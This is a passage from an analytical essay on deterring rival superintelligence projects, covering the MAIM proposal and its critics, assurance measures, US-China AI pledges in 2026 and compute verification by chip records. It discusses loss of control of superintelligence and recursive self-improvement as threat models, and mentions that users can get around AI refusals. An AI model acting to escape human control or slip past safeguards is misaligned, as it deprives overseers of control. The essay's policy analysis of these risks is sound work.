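Having known means to respond is not enough, since they were present in all five cases. A response also seems likely only if the state's conduct shows that it is willing to act. By January 1991 the United States had sent about half a million troops to the Gulf, and by September 2022 it had spent heavily on Ukraine's defence. By contrast, Obama had spent the year before Ghouta visibly trying to stay out of Syria.

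A speaker can give details privately to the one listener it has to deter and stay vague with everyone else. In the illustration, this moves the target from an average of 17.8 to 25, the value for the middle response, without a public argument about bombing. But outsiders can't tell whether a vague public warning is backed by precise private terms or by nothing. Trump and Xi may have told each other more about human control of military AI than either government published, but allies, companies and voters can't rely on terms they have never seen.

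A recognisable breach matters more when the response is unstated, because the speaker already has one excuse for doing nothing and an unclear breach provides another. A nuclear explosion in Ukraine would have been unmistakable. Laboratories and intelligence agencies took months to establish that Syria had used small amounts of sarin, and Assad's forces took advantage of the delay. If an AI system passed a forbidden level of ability inside a guarded data centre, there would be no casualties or soil samples to serve as evidence.

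## Threats to stop a rival's AI project, and the assurances they need

The best-known plan for deterring an AI project relies on detecting that kind of breach from abroad. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

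The United States and China are the main parties, and each threatens the other. A rival that built a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. The threatened responses range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically damaging the infrastructure it needs. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI would be a further escalation.

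The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before the danger arrives. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states can build something more reliable.

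MAIM's clearest line is at recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this would probably take months and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. The proposal also recommends that states spell out an escalation ladder, a series of responses that starts small and covert and grows larger and more open, so that the target has several chances to back down. It recommends inspections, as well as talks to clarify the lines as the technology changes, and advises states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

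MAIM is clearest on two of the five questions that a fully specified commitment answers, namely who judges a breach and who responds. The threatening state does both, so MAIM doesn't need an international body, but the target has no neutral judge to appeal to.

### MAIM as a prediction and as advice

MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly advice about what they should do, and it is possible to accept one without the other. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates them. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three steps, each with a rough probability:

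1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
2. Given that, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI down as predicted. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks but the United States carries on, leading to a confrontation in which neither side yields. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

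According to Delaney, whether MAIM is good advice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they have more time, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates. Different answers can lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might build data centres far from towns and military bases and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that sabotage stays possible and kills few people. Someone who fully accepts MAIM as a prediction but would rather the United States raced ahead might try to make it false by hardening the same data centres and promising severe retaliation.

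### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions drawn from earlier research on deterrence. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. It has no objection to force in principle. The essay begins with a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI doubts that this particular threat would work. Its conditions, slightly reworded, are:

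1. The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.
2. The threatening state can detect a crossing.
3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to act.
5. The rival believes that the threatening state is willing to act.
6. The threatened loss is larger than the rival's possible gain.
7. The rival pays attention to costs and benefits.

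MIRI thinks a red line at recursive self-improvement would come too late to block the unwanted act. A country might get from permitted work, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a decisive weapon before anyone could respond. It could also automate its research bit by bit, so that no single step looked like crossing the line. Moving the line earlier is difficult because a model built to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. If the gap turns out to be shorter, they think inspections could support earlier lines with more margin. Their answer is fair, but it makes the arrangement's safety depend on a forecast of that gap.

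Detecting a crossing is harder still. Developers struggle to predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government has to judge this through spies. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a working threat to get the inspections. To break the circle, MIRI thinks a state would have to threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and the target would have good reason to resist such a threat as blackmail.

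Hendrycks and Khoja start from espionage instead, arguing that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable intelligence service can already see a great deal. This breaks the circle only while security stays lax. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a stable threat of sabotage needs security that keeps models away from terrorists but still lets rival governments look inside and interfere. A company that patches its systems against criminals could therefore unintentionally upset the balance between two nuclear powers.

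MIRI also finds that nobody has defined the line well enough to communicate it. Wildeford makes the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasting AI with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear event to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, and that deterrence doesn't require a precise one, just as courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct without defining it in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line at "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would mean too little to guide anyone.

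The dispute over whether states can carry out the threat is partly about what counts as success. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model and spread their computing across many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also cites two war games in which the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects and AI progress slowed but continued, though it admits this is a small sample.

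Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, made a blunter objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr summarises it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more exposed, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, and protecting everything would take time that a racing country doesn't want to lose. Both sides could be right, since a state may be able to slow a project for months but not destroy it.

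A state must also seem willing to act. An open attack on American or Chinese soil could start a war, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify such an attack. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. MIRI concedes that an escalation ladder could help, since a state can show its determination in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what is at stake. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND authors' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a country that pursues total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. That argument is mainly about justice, but it also bears on credibility, because Sagan lists how legitimate the world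 would find the response among the things an adversary weighs.

The sixth condition, that the loss must outweigh the gain, is the hardest for MAIM to meet. If the prize is permanent dominance, a delay of a few months is a small loss by comparison. The RAND analysis also argued that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. MIRI concludes that the threatening state would have to add punishments beyond the AI project itself, which carry a much greater risk of war.

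But the RAND argument is weaker for a narrow, well-defined red line, which would make the same threat of sabotage more frightening. A country that must give up advanced AI altogether has little left to protect by complying, whereas one that must give up only fully automated research keeps its existing models and the income from them, and could lose both to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A determined rival might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking sabotage, and would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, other states would learn how hostile it was. This argument is more plausible than a claim that sabotage would end the project, but it describes slowing and steering a rival more than deterring one. However, they also say that, in practice, no state would press on at all costs if it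 expected sabotage.

MIRI's findings on the last condition are mixed. Leaders usually dislike gambling with their country's survival, but neither the United States nor China seems content to come second, and fear could make leaders reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies on both sides already understand the stakes, and that nuclear deterrence survived even though leaders never behaved quite as its theory assumed.

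MIRI regards the missing line as MAIM's main flaw. MIRI would rather deter much earlier steps, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. This would delay many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones. MIRI accepts that delay, but a government that expects large economic benefits from AI may not.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025), a scholar of international security at Columbia University, doubts that deterrence suits the development of AI and argues that states will find it easier to deter particular military uses. A state cannot clearly forbid a future capability that it struggles to picture, and it has no reliable signs that a rival is about to reach one. Building the capability also doesn't mean that an army has learned to use it.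 She compares AI with hacking, where great powers have largely failed to deter each other from developing offensive tools but have had more success in deterring specific attacks. However, she allows that a credible threat to energy supplies, data centres or access to chips might influence a rival.

### Does an undefined line slow a race or speed it up?

A vague red line could make a rival cautious long before it reaches the point where the other side would act. It could also persuade the rival to rush through the stage at which the other side might act. Which happens depends largely on how fast the rival can advance.

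Take a project that has entered a grey area, where each month carries a 10% chance that the other side loses patience and sabotages it. Finishing is worth 1,000 to the country that runs the project, and sabotage costs it 100. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Months needed to finish | Chance of finishing first | Expected value of trying |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | −12 |
| 12 | 28% | 211 |
| 6 | 53% | 485 |

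If a red line is vague, a country that would need two years to finish its AI project does better to stay out of the grey area. A country that could finish in six months has a strong reason to go ahead, and to cut the time to three months. The vague line therefore encourages countries to rush, although slower work leaves more time for safety checks. Research on recursive self-improvement might shorten a two-year project to six months.

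It also matters how much the grey area covers. If it covers only fully automated research, a cautious country can stay outside it and still build useful AI. But if it covers ordinary commercial models, every leading country is already inside and can't reduce its exposure by holding back a little.

Even if a clearer line raised the overall chance of sabotage to 90%, the country would still gain by trying. A one-in-ten chance of winning 1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing 100 give an expected gain of 10. With a prize that large, the country holds back only if sabotage is more than about 91% likely. Mazarr observes that a country that can finish before its rival strikes in effect has a veto over the rival's threat, and the rival knows this too. The rival may therefore strike early, on poor evidence. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of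 AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja don't deny this danger, but they attribute it to the AI race rather than to MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM, and would do so without an agreed escalation ladder or regular talks. Mazarr disagrees with them about the race. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no country gets a single chance to seize control. If he is right, there is no obvious place for MAIM to draw a red line, but there is also much less for it to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that no government can risk its survival on the assumption that the AI companies are wrong about this.

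The defenders also give examples of vague lines that seem to have held. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has taken down the US power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to trigger that response. Delaney mentions Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down but would probably be bolder if it were sure that none ever would.

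Both examples are reasonable evidence that vague red lines can deter. They are weaker evidence for AI, because a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace is easy to recognise, and the other side could still respond to either. A country that successfully crossed a red line on superintelligence might never face the consequences.

Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja make this point, as does Delaney, who expects China to start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. This works only if the target understands what happened. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. But while the most covert sabotage is the least likely to start a war, it is also the least useful as a warning, because developers whose training run fails for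 no known reason can't tell that they have crossed a line, or whose line it was.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat deters a country only to the extent that complying is safer than crossing the line. A country might gain 20 by crossing and lose 100 if sabotaged. If it expects a 60% chance of sabotage when it crosses and a 50% chance when it complies, crossing raises its expected loss by only 10, so it goes ahead. Reducing the risk when it complies to 10% would mean that crossing raises its expected loss by 50, which would deter it without making the threat any harsher.

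Under MAIM, a country that stops at the line needs to believe that its rival won't sabotage the work it is still allowed to do and won't use the pause to overtake it. Delaney thinks that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He also thinks China would accept limits on itself if it feared superintelligence enough to attack over it.

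Lonergan adds that if a government hands its response to AI agents, or can carry it out too quickly for anyone to call it off, a target that backs down at the last moment may suffer anyway. Automation can therefore make a threat more believable while weakening the assurance that a target who complies will be spared.

Instead of threats, Mazarr would have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also spread out, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise seek stability by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, under which projects are meant to stay exposed to attack. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war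 between the superpowers because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy.

Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough. His plan also partly undermines these promises, because concealing data centres makes it harder for a rival to see that a country is keeping its word about what it does inside them.

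### Promising not to use an advantage

Either side could also try to remove the reason for sabotage. China would have less reason to attack an American project if it believed the United States would never use superintelligence to threaten China's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this idea, saying that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. Patell and Guest have doubts about such a promise too, but they object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a country could deliberately earn that trust. Patell and Guest look for ways to do so, beginning with a simple model.

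State A will soon have overwhelming power. It gains *V* from dominating State B if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. B doesn't know which type A is. B can start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*, or it can wait and risk being dominated by an aggressive A, in which case B loses more than *c*.

Suppose A makes a promise and would lose *m* by breaking it. An aggressive A keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*, the value it places on dominance. If dominance is worth 1,000 to A, the prospect of losing a reputation worth 50 won't deter it. If *m* were at least 1,000, B could rely on the promise without knowing whether A is aggressive.

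Sinking costs does even less to reassure B. Money that A has already spent is gone whether it dominates B or not, so dominance is still worth *V* more to it than restraint. In Fearon's model a bluffer won't pay for a costly mobilisation, but here the insincere government has more reason to pay than the sincere one, because both want to avoid a preventive war and the insincere one also wants its chance to dominate. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest see only one small benefit, which is that voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the country had also wasted money on it.

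This leaves two approaches that are more promising. With a reducible cost, the United States would hand over something valuable and get it back only if it kept its commitments. What Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate other countries, whatever a later government wanted. They suggest several kinds of measures, some of which the United States could start on soon.

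| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave | The systems would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government | Users can often get around refusals, and officials could change the documents |
| Appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint | Decisions would rest with people who have shown they value sovereignty | People leave office, and power may change them |
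| Let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons | More people could object before anyone used the weapons | Rivals might conclude that such weapons are close |
| Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Breaking the promise would cost more at home | Gaps for short or covert operations |
| Keep many American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them after a breach | The loss may be small beside the gain |
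| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The United States couldn't use them to strike first | They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and someone might fool their sensors |
| Lock or degrade important American assets automatically after a first strike | The penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to impose it | A false alarm could be disastrous |

The last three are speculative. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and aren't sure it should.

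Some of the difficulties come from how laws are drafted. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end within hours, so the bill would have allowed a president to launch one without consulting Congress. Laws on covert action also leave gaps, since a president can delay telling the full intelligence committees, in some cases indefinitely.

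If the United States deposited cash abroad and got it back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while American companies use them remotely. But if powerful AI made the United States vastly richer, the country might not care about losing the chips. Patell and Guest suggest raising the stake as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant United States might also try to take its property back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

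Automatic penalties have a partial precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. A similar rule for AI would have to cover new systems as well as existing ones, or a government could build replacements that it didn't cover.

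How much reassurance a rival needs depends on how sure it is that the United States could and would dominate it. It attacks only if the chance of being dominated, multiplied by what it would then lose, is greater than what it would lose in a preventive war. Suppose it puts the chance that dominance is technically possible at 50%, the chance that the United States achieves it first at 50%, and the chance that Americans would then exploit it at 80%, for an overall risk of 20%. If the rival would lose 1,000 by being dominated and 150 by fighting a preventive war, its expected loss from waiting is 200, so it attacks.

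Suppose a package of modest measures lowers the last of those estimates from 80% to 50%. The overall risk falls to 12.5% and the expected loss from waiting falls to 125, so the rival does not attack, even though it still thinks the United States is as likely as not to abuse its power.

This is why Patell and Guest would combine several measures even though each is weak alone. It also suggests that the measures are most useful while the rival still doubts that dominance is possible, because the same reassurance would not be enough once it became sure. If the first two chances in the example each rose to 90%, the rival would attack unless it put the chance of American aggression below about 19%.

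The assurance may need to last only as long as the rival expects to be behind. If the rival expects to catch up within five years, a deposit or an automatic penalty that covered those years might be enough, but a rival that expects to fall further behind every year would need a guarantee with no end date.

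## Pledges between governments: from shared words to verified limits

Governments usually put a promise in writing if they want it to outlast the people who made it. They can do this in a treaty, a joint statement or a press release, and outsiders need a way to tell how much each document commits a government to do.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) grades agreements on three scales. Obligation is how firmly the agreement legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules.

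Two of these scales overlap with the five questions. Precision concerns what a commitment forbids, and delegation concerns who judges a breach and who responds to it. The five questions don't cover obligation, because governments can answer all of them in a document they declare non-binding.

Abbott and colleagues class the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as binding and precise but low on delegation, because no court or agency oversaw the two countries and each monitored the other. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept outside oversight of an AI agreement, but they may not need it if they write precise rules and can each see whether the other is following them.

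### Do governments comply because little was asked of them?

Most governments keep most of their international agreements, even though few agreements name a serious punishment for a breach. Scholars disagree about why.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments rarely sign treaties they intend to break, because negotiators spend years shaping the text into something their governments can accept. Breaches usually result from unclear wording, or from a government lacking the money, officials or control over private companies to do what it promised. Chayes and Chayes would respond with clearer definitions, monitoring, technical help and extensive discussion. They regard sanctions as expensive and mostly irrelevant to these problems.

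Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute what it shows. They measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what governments would have done without it. If a village set a speed limit of 70 on a lane too narrow for anyone to drive at 40, compliance would be perfect, but the limit wouldn't change how anyone drove. A deeper agreement gives governments more to gain from cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment to hold.

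If Chayes and Chayes are right, an army might break a vague AI pledge, such as a promise of "human involvement", without meaning to, because nobody told its officers what the phrase required. The remedy would be to define it. If Downs and his colleagues are right, both armies will probably keep the promise, but only because it requires so little, and we can't infer from their compliance how they would treat a more demanding one. Vagueness makes this worse, since each government can interpret the pledge as requiring only what it already does.

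Each view seems right about a different kind of pledge. Telling a rival about an accident requires fairly little sacrifice, so better definitions and regular meetings may be enough to get governments to do it. A country that agreed to limit how powerful its AI may become would give up a great deal, and it is hard to believe that talks alone would make it keep to that limit.

### What governments and campaigners wrote before Shenzhen

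On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words, which makes it firmer than much of what followed. It is also shallow, in Downs and his colleagues' sense. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so Biden made no new concession. The statement still had some value, because China had said much less in public about its own practice.

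The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a demand addressed to governments, so it binds nobody. Its signatories wanted the red lines to be operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. At the start of December that year, governments had no such red lines in place.

Trump and Xi took a smaller step when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the channel and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's account added that the two sides could jointly prevent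 the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

The incident channel forbids nothing, so nobody can violate it as they could a ban, but it can still fail. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece, compares it with the telephone link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident, and neither has said what warning it would owe the other. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, the two governments still had to settle the details on 19 November. Chayes and Chayes would probably see the unsettled details as normal. Their approach recommends this sort of arrangement, provided that the governments complete it.

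A few days before Xi's visit, 22 political leaders launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN General Assembly. The Tribune reported that they came from 20 countries and the European Union and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. They asked companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review. They also wanted governments to share standards and report serious incidents to one another, and the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

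The leaders' declaration is the fullest of the governments' own texts, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to it, did not sign. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the declaration and asked for tougher measures. One is for every country to shut its market to AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The leaders who signed could impose this penalty without American or Chinese consent, although a country with a small market would gain little leverage from it.

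### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on the business channel CNBC that they had reached some agreement on military AI.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways during that interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). He also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target would violate the first, broader version but might be allowed under the second.

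By contrast, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi was urging this, not describing agreed terms, and he was not reported as mentioning armies. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published before Washington had released its own account, reported that the Chinese readout did record a joint promise of greater cooperation on AI.

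VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Bessent's agreement appeared in no written statement. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks, fuel supplies, UN reform and the legal immunity of state officials. Putin then conceded that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Since the governments could agree on written language about fuel supplies, they could presumably have done the same for human control of weapons if both Washington and Beijing had wanted to.

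In his speech to the APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. The next day, at the White House, he said of himself and Xi that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", without saying what they would contain or when they would appear, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He may object to rules written by many countries and accept rules written by two. But he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar interviewed by the newspaper, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

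TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has defined "major" or "involved", or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves forty recommendations in a minute is still "involved" in each of them, despite having almost no time to assess them. Chayes and Chayes would expect this sort of breach, in which nobody sets out to cheat.

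There are reasons to expect both countries to keep the understanding, in the loose sense that neither will openly give a machine control of a war. Neither wants a war that starts by mistake, and a Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 already required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which Downs and his colleagues would take as a fair sign that it demands very little.

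| Text | What does it forbid? | Who judges? | What follows? | Who carries it out? | When may it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | A decision to use nuclear weapons without human control | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Left to governments; sample lines only | A future international body | "Robust" enforcement, not described | Future treaty bodies and national regulators | Blank |
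| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing; promises talks and a channel | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No outright ban; wants testing and published safety protocols | Outside reviewers; perhaps a UN body | States would meet when systems cross a threshold | Governments; perhaps a UN body | Blank |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations with no human involved | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

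The governments that control the most advanced AI have specified almost nothing, while the most complete rows in the table come from people who don't control it. All five texts score low on obligation, and only the Biden-Xi statement is close to precise.

### Deadlines for a wider agreement

In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a new deadline for governments. He wants them to agree by late 2027 on a way of handling AI's dangers that includes every part of the world, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

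On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the Group of 20 (G20), the forum of the largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

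Burnham's proposal suggests who might judge a breach, which Trump and Xi have not done, but he named no penalty. G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning that waiting until then would be too slow. In September he had offered Britain to the UN as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Britain was not, however, among the countries behind the leaders' call that same week, according to The Tribune. A broker may have good reason not to join other countries' calls, but Burnham is asking others to sign a text when Britain chose not to join the closest available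 equivalent.

The Miami summit looks unpromising for any of this. The American hosts have built the agenda around deregulation, energy and innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, a remark that WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts with Burnham's warning. But Xi is expected to attend the summit, which runs on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* reports that Trump told Fox News the two would meet there. If the two governments mean to define a "major" operation or an "incident", the summit is their next obvious chance.

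### How inspection can stand in for a penalty

None of these texts names a punishment, but a treaty between great powers can work without one if each side can see what the other is doing. Inspectors make a breach more likely to be discovered, and the other side can then respond by abandoning its own limits, even if the treaty doesn't specify that punishment.

Suppose two countries agree to limit their AI projects, and the agreement is worth 30 to each of them for as long as it lasts. A country that cheats gains an extra 2 a month until its rival finds out and withdraws. If the rival has a 5% chance of noticing each month, cheating lasts 20 months on average and gains 40, which is more than the 30 the cheating country loses when the agreement ends. If inspections raise the monthly chance to 20%, cheating lasts about five months and gains only 10. The threat to withdraw is also credible, because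 a country that learns it is the only one restraining itself will want to stop. The Alliance's threat of war against the Empire failed because carrying it out would have gone against the Alliance's own interest.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was hundreds of miles inside the border. The treaty named no penalty. The United States said it would sign no further agreement on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. The rule was precise, the breach was visible from space, and the Soviet Union wanted an agreement the Americans could withhold.

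The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles let each side inspect the other's sites for 13 years. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. We can't tell from one case whether continued inspections would have saved the treaty, but they would have made it easier to settle whether Russia had tested a banned missile.

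Inspection can substitute for stated enforcement only if it gives enough warning. If a country discovers a secret AI project after the project has delivered a decisive advantage, it is too late to respond by withdrawing cooperation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, for instance to record the data passing between them. The other three depend on people and include measures such as whistleblower protection programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a government that defeats one would still have to get past the others.

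The chip-based layers would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country declares its data centres and the chips inside them.
2. Devices that neither side can secretly alter keep a sealed record of what the chips compute.
3. The country declares what each large job was, for example training a model of a stated size.
4. Inspectors pick pieces of that work at random and run them again on a small, jointly trusted set of machines.
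5. If the results don't match the sealed record, the declaration was false.

The sealed record is meant to let a company prove how it used its chips without handing over its models or data.

Sampling makes the task manageable, as Shavit (2023) showed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for forbidden training. An inspector who checks the records of 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was misused. This assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips and that nobody can forge the records.

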